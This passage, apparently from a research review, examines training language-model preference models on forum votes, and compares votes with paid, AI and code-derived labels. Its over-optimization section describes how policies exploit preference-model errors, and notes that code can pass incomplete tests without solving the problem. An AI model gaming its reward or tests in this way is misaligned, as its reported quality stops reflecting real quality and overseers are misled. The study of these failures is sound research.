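| 101 and 9 | 0.91 | 2.32 | 1 |
| 15 and 14 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 14 and 9 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 |

The best gap is close to the logarithm of the vote ratio, which Rosset and colleagues also used for their margin, though with a different base. If each voter chose between the two answers, the formula would also correct the exaggerated certainty of vote totals. For example, a 60 to 40 split among 100 readers would give a target of 0.60 instead of 1. But Reddit users can upvote both comments or see only one, and the published points are net totals. A target of 0.91 is therefore a useful measure of how clear the result was, but it doesn't estimate the share of readers who preferred the first comment.

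The researchers tested the method on Reddit votes from the Stanford Human Preferences data with two language models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of the same models before preference training, so a win rate of 50% means no change. These are the results on general instructions from outside Reddit:

| Method | Pythia | Pythia, corrected for length | LLaMA | LLaMA, corrected for length |
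|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.92 | 55.88 | 32.66 | 24.19 |
| DPO with every label 30% uncertain | 49.61 | 49.83 | 52.12 | 45.21 |
| DPO with vote targets | 57.05 | 56.70 | 55.42 | 49.63 |

For Pythia, the vote targets improved on DPO by about 1 point, less than the standard deviation of 1.5 points on the uncorrected win rates. Ordinary DPO made LLaMA much worse, and the vote targets prevented this. They raised the uncorrected win rate by 23 points over ordinary DPO, but treating every label as 30% uncertain raised it by 19, so most of the gain didn't require the votes. After the correction for length, no method made LLaMA better than it had been before preference training.

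The length correction matters here because, in the Reddit data, winners with a large lead were about 15% longer than winners with a small one. Giving large leads more weight therefore also teaches the policy to write longer answers.

The researchers also added vote targets to identity preference optimization, a related method that aims for a fixed score gap. They report improvements over both original methods on every measure, but their results include two small exceptions. With LLaMA, the uncorrected win rate on general instructions fell from 51.88 to 51.69. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's ratings replaced votes, Pythia's length-corrected win rate on the same instructions fell from 58.12 to 56.55.

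Vote targets make direct training on Reddit pairs safer, but the model still learns from the same answers. When asked to classify the sentiment of a tweet about a useful paper, LLaMA trained with identity preference optimization agreed that it was a very good paper and began complaining about jerks. The researchers suspect such replies reflect Reddit, where engaging but unhelpful comments often win votes.

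### Over-optimization

Any method that searches for high scores will also find responses that the preference model overrates. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and an unrelated error, and both vary equally. The highest-scoring of 64 responses will then be about 1.7 standard deviations above average in quality, and its error will be just as far above average, so half of its lead in score comes from error.

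In this simple case, quality still rises with N, but more slowly than the score. Quality can fall if the preference model's largest errors occur in unusual responses that it never saw in training. A search over a few ordinary responses rarely finds these errors, but a long search will. Over-optimization is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Bai and colleagues tested whether a policy overfits to its preference model by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They trained a policy with one model and used the other to check its progress. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy higher. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. This test can miss errors that both models share. Both had the same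 forum pretraining, so if training on votes had led them to overrate a certain kind of answer, comparing their scores would not have revealed it.

Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the score rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported in 2023 that true quality follows a similar curve at first and then declines. Aouad and colleagues extended this work by asking how far a policy can safely move when its preference model has trained on M comparisons. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

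σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the divergence, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. While K is smaller, the policy can still learn more from the comparisons, but once the other term is smaller, increasing K cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimization.

The share p is hard to measure, but an assumed value shows how slowly the limit grows. If p is 1%, then 5,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 4.6 nats, and 500,000 support about 9.2. Using 100 times as many comparisons therefore doubles the useful divergence and raises the maximum gain by about 41%. In best-of-N sampling, where the divergence is roughly log N − 1, the useful N would grow about a hundredfold. These figures are upper limits, and the provably achievable gain grows more slowly.

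They tested the predicted growth in an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter preference model stood in for people. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs, which they used to train smaller preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each small model then chose among up to 8,192 responses, and the large model's scores were taken as the true quality of its choices. For the smallest model, the highest quality reached at any N was nearly linear in √(log M), with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A linear fit to log M was almost as good, at 0.990, while a fit to M itself was much worse, at 0.571. The results therefore support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root.

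The pattern also held when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the labels. That is mildly reassuring for forum data, which is noisy, but they didn't test consistent bias, such as extra votes for early answers. No people judged the responses, and no policy went through reinforcement learning. The experiment also doesn't show whether millions of forum pairs would allow a policy to move further before its quality declines. Repeating the experiment with small models that start from WorldPM would help answer that.

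### Rewards from programs and references

The risk of over-optimization is one reason to avoid preference models where a better check exists. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. The reward, the number that guides reinforcement learning, then depends on the result. A wrong answer gets no reward, however polished it is, and the check remains just as strict when the policy starts writing in a way no judge has seen before.

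Wang and colleagues describe how, since 2021, such rewards have come to replace much of what the preference model was used for. For factual claims, developers increasingly retrieve documents to compare with the response. Where a reference answer exists, a language model can check whether the response matches it. These checks have limits too, since a program can pass incomplete tests without solving the problem, and a correct solution can still be hard to follow.

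This change makes preference pretraining less valuable where it has worked best. WorldPM's accuracy improved most clearly on tests with checkable answers, and developers often no longer need a preference model for such tasks. Wang and colleagues consider preference models indispensable for subjective tasks such as creative writing, and they say it is an open question how to combine the models' scores with other rewards.

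## Forum votes compared with human and AI judgments

When no program can check an answer, a developer has to decide whose judgments a preference model will learn. Developers use public votes, pay people to compare responses, have a language model compare them, or build pairs in which the origin of each text determines the label.

### Who judges, and what they judge

| Source | Judges | Their task | Judgments behind each label | Writers of the texts | Separate judgment of harm |
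|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange and Reddit votes | Visitors who choose to vote | Vote up or down, for any reason | From one or two to thousands | People | No |
| Anthropic's 2022 comparisons | Crowd workers | Pick the more helpful response, or the more harmful one | One | Language models | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | Trained annotators | Rate each response on five qualities | Several | Mostly language models | No |
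| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | Pick the better of two anonymous responses | One | Language models | No |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Score each response on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty | One model's scores | Language models | No |

A Stack Exchange voter often has the problem in the question and can run the suggested code before voting. A paid judge usually doesn't need the answer and may be unable to test it, but follows written instructions and sees both responses side by side. A voter may never have read the answer that received fewer votes.

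Paid judges can also compare whatever the policy currently writes, as Anthropic's did when it retrained its assistant every week, while votes exist only for texts that people chose to post. An experiment in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* suggests that the choice of texts can matter a lot. A 3-billion-parameter policy wrote new responses throughout training, and a small preference model labelled them. When the labeller had been trained only on a fixed set of Anthropic's comparisons, the resulting policy beat its starting version on 55% of prompts, according to a separate preference model. With a different labeller of the same size, the figure was 85%. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the mismatch between the fixed pairs and the policy's new responses. But the better labeller didn't change during training either, so the breadth of its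 training data may explain the difference instead.

Votes cost much less than judgments from paid workers. In Rosset and colleagues' study of Stack Exchange answers, the contractor Scale AI paid judges at least $15 an hour, and at least three judges compared each pair. If a judge needed ten minutes to compare two long answers, three judgments would cost $7.50 in wages, and a million pairs would cost $7.5 million. With votes, a developer pays only for processing and for any licence to use the data.

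The most serious gap in forum votes is the lack of information about harm. Voters can reject a dangerous answer, but the vote total doesn't show why, and forum questions rarely include the requests that developers most want a model to refuse. Judgments of helpfulness are a poor substitute for comparisons about harm, as Anthropic found when it trained preference models mainly on helpfulness.

### How far paid judges agree

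In Rosset and colleagues' study, judges compared answers to 500 difficult research questions on a six-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If this kappa measures agreement on which answer won, and each side won about equally often, two judges chose the same answer in about 71% of pairs. If it measures agreement on all six grades, and judges used them equally often, two judges gave the same grade only about half the time.

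The first reading gives a rough ceiling for preference models. If all pairs were equally hard, an additional judge would agree with the majority of three about 77% of the time. A preference model that agreed with the majority 70% of the time would therefore be only about 7 percentage points below human performance.

Vote totals are easier to predict than paid workers' choices. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers at Google trained one language model, PaLM 2 S, separately on three datasets. It correctly predicted 83.2% of the held-out labels in SHP, Stanford's dataset of Reddit votes, compared with 78.7% of paid workers' choices between summaries and 76.6% of their choices on harmlessness.

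Forum votes are more predictable than summary judgments, but that doesn't make them better labels. Vote totals exaggerate modest majorities, which makes the labels more predictable, as do biases such as a preference for longer comments. In reinforcement learning, the policy trained for helpfulness with the SHP data won 63.0% of comparisons with a baseline, while the one trained on summary judgments won 87%. The more predictable labels did not produce the larger improvement, although the tasks differ and a larger PaLM 2 model judged both.

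### Stack Exchange votes and ArmoRM

When choosing their data, Wang and colleagues compared their vote-trained models with ArmoRM, an openly available preference model that learned from curated judgments. The Stack Exchange model used 800,000 pairs and no paid comparisons. These are the percentages of test pairs that each model ranked correctly:

| Benchmark | Source of the test labels | Stack Exchange votes | ArmoRM |
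|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | Chatbot Arena users | 62.8 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | Checks against known answers | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| RMB | GPT-4, with checks by people | 76.7 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | Several sources, including deliberately flawed responses | 84.4 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | Known answers and inserted errors, among others | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Mean | | 71.7 | 72.4 |

The averages are nearly equal. Votes did better on the two benchmarks that mostly record a judge's overall preference, while ArmoRM did better on those where many of the worse responses contain a definite error.

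The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the vote-trained model started from Qwen2.5-7B and ArmoRM from Llama 3 8B, an older language model. A better starting model may explain part of the vote-trained model's result. The result also applies only to Stack Exchange, because the models trained on Reddit and Quora votes scored far below ArmoRM on average.

Neither column shows current best scores. Curated collections have since grown, including the one in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for which people and AI systems selected pairs together. ArmoRM is a reference point here for what votes alone could do, not the strongest rival.

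### What upvotes alone got wrong about chatbot answers

In 2023, Rosset and colleagues found that their 220-million-parameter preference model, trained only on Stack Exchange votes, gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. The ArmoRM comparison, by contrast, suggests that preference models trained on human-written pairs transfer easily to model-written test responses.

It also did poorly at ranking chatbot answers against one another. On the 500 research questions, it agreed with the majority of paid judges in only 38.3% of comparisons, well below the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-4 and ChatGPT answered the same question, the judges preferred GPT-4's answer 94% of the time, but the preference model agreed with them in 28% of cases. Random errors would have left agreement near 50%, so the model must have learned something from the votes that led it to score the judges'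 preferred answers lower.

Rosset and colleagues then added pairs designed to teach particular principles, which they called axioms. Each version trained for the same 16,000 updates, so the new pairs replaced some of the vote pairs instead of extending the training. The researchers also had human judges check each kind of pair, and dropped any kind whose intended winner the judges preferred less than 70% of the time.

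| Training pairs | Agreement with the paid majority |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% |
| Also a question's own answer over an answer to a related question | 34.2% |
| Also ChatGPT answers written with search results over ones written without | 56.5% |
| Also accurate answers over corrupted ones, and relevant evidence over irrelevant evidence | 65.9% |
| Also a merger of the two most popular answers over a less popular answer | 66.8% |

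The off-topic pairs had greatly improved the ranking of Stack Exchange answers but didn't improve the ranking of chatbot answers, probably because people had written both texts in each pair. The large improvement came with the next group, in which ChatGPT had written both answers, one with passages from a web search and one without. The preference model could no longer separate them by how much each sounded like a forum answer, so it had to use differences within the chatbot's own style.

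A language model made the corrupted answers by breaking an accurate answer into separate claims, changing them to be false but believable, and joining them again. These pairs and the ones about irrelevant evidence added another 9 points. Merging popular answers added less than 1 point.

The last kind of pair may also have introduced an error. In every such pair, a language model wrote the merged answer and a person wrote the answer ranked below it. When trained on votes alone, the preference model scored the merged answer above the most popular human answer in 26% of cases, and after training on mergers it did so in 97%. It could have learned to give higher scores to thorough answers, or to machine-written ones. Human judges in the same study preferred ChatGPT's answers to the most popular human ones by only 57% to 43%.

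Rosset and colleagues saw signs of the second problem in their larger, 7-billion-parameter version, and tried using GPT-4's ratings to set the margin for each pair. The share of mergers scored above the top human answer then fell from 99% to 59%. They recommend graded ratings like these to guard against overfitting to the style and length of chatbot answers.

### Why the later vote-trained model did better

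The 2025 model was trained on Stack Exchange votes without axiomatic pairs, yet it predicted Chatbot Arena users' choices better than ArmoRM did. Training on votes therefore doesn't always lead to the failure seen in 2023.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the change. Rosset and colleagues also tested StackLLaMA's 7-billion-parameter preference model, which was trained on 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers. On human comparisons of answers from WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, it picked the answer people preferred 56.1% of the time, slightly less often than always choosing the longer answer (56.7%). The later model was trained on eight times as many pairs and started from a newer model, whose pretraining data probably included far more chatbot text.

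On the WebGPT comparisons, the added pairs raised the small model's accuracy from 51.1% to 58.1%, only slightly above the accuracy of choosing by length.

### AI judgments as labels

A language model can judge pairs on demand, without a contract, and apply the same instructions to all of them, but its judgments differ from people's. In Rosset and colleagues' test, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority in 65.4% of comparisons, slightly less often than their best small preference model. GPT-4 called 8.9% of the pairs ties, however. If the published figure counts ties as misses, giving half credit for each would raise GPT-4's score to about 70%, ahead of the small model.

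Some of the disagreement was systematic. People preferred answers from Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot, to ChatGPT's in 31% of comparisons, while GPT-4 preferred them in 56%. A preference model trained on GPT-4's labels would learn that difference. A newer judge might make different errors, but consistency alone wouldn't show that it shared people's preferences.

A much smaller judge can also help. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence*, a language model with between 125 million and 500 million parameters learns from a share of the human-labelled pairs, normally 30%, and then labels the rest. The policy trains on these new labels by direct preference optimization or a similar method, with each pair weighted by the small model's confidence:

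confidence = 2 / (1 + exp(−score gap)) − 1

A gap of 0 gives a weight of 0, so the pair has no effect. A gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 4 gives 0.96.

The researchers compared this directly with Reddit votes on four subreddits from SHP, about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. The figures are the share of prompts on which the trained policy outscored its own starting version, averaged over all four subreddits and policies of 7 and 14 billion parameters:

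| Labels | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 53.9% |
| Small model's labels | 55.8% |
| Small model's labels, weighted by confidence | 56.6% |

Confidence weighting did better than the original votes in all eight combinations of subreddit and policy. But the small model was trained on votes, so the method makes the votes less noisy rather than adding an independent source of preference. It replaces the result of one Reddit thread with an estimate based on similar threads, which reduces the effect of luck.

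The comparison has two weaknesses. A preference model, not people, scored the results. The starting versions also differed, because each policy had first learned to imitate the texts its own labels marked as better. A higher percentage may therefore partly reflect a weaker starting version.

On other data, a small model with 125 million parameters, trained on 30% of the pairs, agreed with Anthropic's crowd workers on only 67% of the harmlessness comparisons and 65% of the helpfulness ones. Policies trained on its labels still often scored higher than those trained on the workers' choices. If that result holds when people judge the responses, many of the workers' individual choices must have been noisy. The method cannot correct a bias shared by the labels it learns from, and it became less reliable when the researchers deliberately mislabelled harmful responses as good.

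### Posts without votes

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, use public posts but ignore the votes. Their method treats a post as a statement of what its author considers a good answer:

1. A language model reads the post and writes a question that it could answer.
2. The same model checks that the post contains enough information, and drops the question if it doesn't.
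3. The policy writes several responses to the question.
4. A preference model that accepts reference answers scores each response with the post beside it.
5. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a ranked pair, on which the policy trains.

Suppose someone writes that a cast-iron pan sears steak better than a grill. The question becomes how best to cook a steak, and a response recommending the pan will tend to score higher than one recommending the grill. The policy generates both responses, which avoids the gap between forum writing and chatbot writing.

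The researchers applied this to 60,000 texts from a public collection that includes web pages, Stack Exchange posts and code. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the model's answers with its own. The length-corrected win rate rose from 17.1% before training to 35.9%. With 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and the same preference model, but no reference posts, the win rate reached 26.6%.

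About half of the 9-point advantage came from using the posts as references. The new questions alone gave 31.1%, and randomly chosen posts gave only 16.7%, below the untrained policy. The posts also raised the preference model's agreement with GPT-4 Turbo from 55% to 66% on 202 pairs, with ties counted as half. With a weaker version of Mistral, the whole method gained only 2 points over UltraFeedback's prompts. It did not improve mathematics or coding.

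Tan and colleagues mainly compared their method with UltraFeedback, not with votes, so their experiment can't show whether a post is more useful as a reference than as the winner of a vote. The method uses posts that vote-based recipes discard, including single answers that never received a vote. But it also gives one author's opinion as much weight as a consensus, and Tan and colleagues warn that such authors may be biased or wrong, and may not know that anyone is training on their words.

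Training on the posts barely changed accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test, which went from 71.9% to 72.0%. Adding 1,000 unsafe texts lowered accuracy to 71.5%. This is reassuring about moderate contamination, but the test only measures whether a model chooses the safe option, not how well it responds to a harmful request.

### Labels from the origin of the text

If one language model is known to be stronger than another, a developer can label its output as better without asking anyone. In *CodePMP*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this idea for preference pretraining. They collected source code from GitHub and had a language model describe what each piece does. Two coding models, one with 6.7 billion parameters and one with 1.3 billion, then each wrote a program to fit the description, and the researchers labelled the larger model's program as better. The dataset covers 28 million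 files and 19 billion tokens.

Individual labels can be wrong, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better program. Yu and colleagues suggest running the programs to catch such cases. On average the labels were good enough to transfer from code to other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on pairs from each task, without and then with the code pretraining:

| Starting model | Mathematics | Logic (ReClor) | Logic (LogiQA 2.0) |
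|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 72.3 → 81.9 | 75.8 → 79.4 | 75.4 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 87.8 → 92.7 | 86.2 → 87.4 | 82.6 → 84.4 |

They also report that when the preference model chose among several solutions, fine-tuning on 500 examples after code pretraining worked as well as fine-tuning on 40,000 without it. As with forum pretraining, the advantage shrank as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

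Yu and colleagues kept the language loss from the 2021 recipe and tested how much it helped a small preference model. The model chose among 256 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. Its choice was correct 36.2% of the time after pretraining with the pairwise loss alone, 37.2% with the language loss alone and 41.0% with both. This supports the 2021 finding on a newer language model, though the pretraining used code pairs rather than votes.

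In a direct comparison, preference models pretrained on the GitHub pairs chose better solutions to mathematics problems than models pretrained on pairs from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, and the gap widened as the number of candidate solutions grew. The test conditions were unfavorable to votes, because the model had between 1 and 2 billion parameters and the problems had checkable answers. WorldPM's smallest model, at 1.5 billion parameters, had not improved on any test of that kind. The result is a good reason to prefer code pairs for a small mathematics checker, but it is weak evidence about which data works better for judging advice or creative writing.

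### POLAR and WorldPM

POLAR, the method in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removes even the assumption that one writer is better. Its pretraining asks only whether two responses came from the same language model. For each prompt, the researchers take two responses from one model, A1 and A2, and one from another, B1. The preference model reads two responses at a time and learns to give a higher score to A1 with A2 than to A1 with B1:

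loss = log(1 + exp(score(A1, B1) − score(A1, A2)))

After this stage, the score measures the similarity of two responses rather than their quality. It is useful when one of them is a good reference answer, because a response that resembles it is probably good too. Fine-tuning on human rankings then teaches the model which similarities matter.

Only computing power limits the supply of such pairs. The loss fell predictably as models grew from 50 million to 1 billion parameters. The researchers fitted it as proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0425, so each doubling of size cut it by about 3%. Like the loss on forum votes, this loss measures how well a model does the pretraining task, not how well it predicts what people prefer.

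The researchers compared POLAR with a version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and with Skywork-Reward, an earlier relative of Skywork-Reward-V2. Each preference model guided the reinforcement learning of four policies, which the researchers tested on 20 benchmarks:

| Preference model | Pretraining on pairs | Reference answer in reinforcement learning | Mean score of the four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
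| None (policies before training) | – | – | 55.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | None | No | 58.1 |
| WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback | Forum votes | No | 59.0 |
| POLAR-1.8B | Same or different policy | Yes | 61.1 |
| POLAR-7B | Same or different policy | Yes | 62.7 |

WorldPM outperformed Skywork-Reward for every policy, which is a good result for forum pretraining, though WorldPM is also more than twice as large. POLAR's lead over WorldPM is harder to interpret because only POLAR received a reference answer during reinforcement learning.

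Tests with one policy, InternLM3-8B, help separate the causes. The policy reached 63.2 with POLAR-7B and 60.5 with WorldPM. It reached 60.8, slightly above the WorldPM result, with a version of POLAR-7B that skipped the pretraining stage, and 59.7 without both pretraining and the reference. Pretraining thus contributed about 2.4 points and the reference about 1, but these figures don't measure how WorldPM would perform with a reference and the same fine-tuning data.

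POLAR also beat WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points at predicting which of two responses people preferred. This comparison was fairer because the researchers tried the other models both with and without the reference and kept the better result. But POLAR did about as well on this test without its pretraining, so its lead doesn't show that learning to tell policies apart is better preparation than learning from votes.

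The need for a reference is also a practical limit, because people or a strong language model have to supply one for every training prompt. For a poem or a difficult personal decision, a good response may not resemble the reference at all.

### Whose preferences the labels carry

Supporters of votes can argue that the judges are numerous and independent. Thousands of people, each with a reason to care about the question, vote without instructions from an AI developer. They judge subjects from cooking to engineering, by standards that predate the training of chatbots. A dozen contractors, by contrast, may agree mainly because they follow the same guideline, and the preference model then learns the views of whoever wrote it.

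But forum voters are self-selected. They use a particular site, read the question and bother to vote, and they can see how others have already voted. More votes make the result more stable but don't make the voters more representative. Some research cited by Tan and colleagues found that about 16% of Reddit users had published toxic posts, so a crowd's size alone doesn't make it a safe guide to acceptable conduct.

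Paid judges are no more representative than forum voters, but a developer can find out who they are, show them the same two responses, hide the authors' names and measure how often the judges disagree. Most importantly, the developer can ask them to choose the more accurate response rather than the more charming one, or the safer response rather than the more helpful one.

The choice between forum votes and human or AI judgments depends partly on whether they disagree because of mistakes or different aims. Clear, relevant answers are useful almost everywhere, which is probably why votes on mathematics questions can help a model judge everyday chat. But how an assistant should respond to a question about a dangerous dose of medicine is a policy decision. Voters might reward a direct number, a warning or a joke, and collecting more votes would measure their preference more precisely without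 giving a developer a reason to adopt it.
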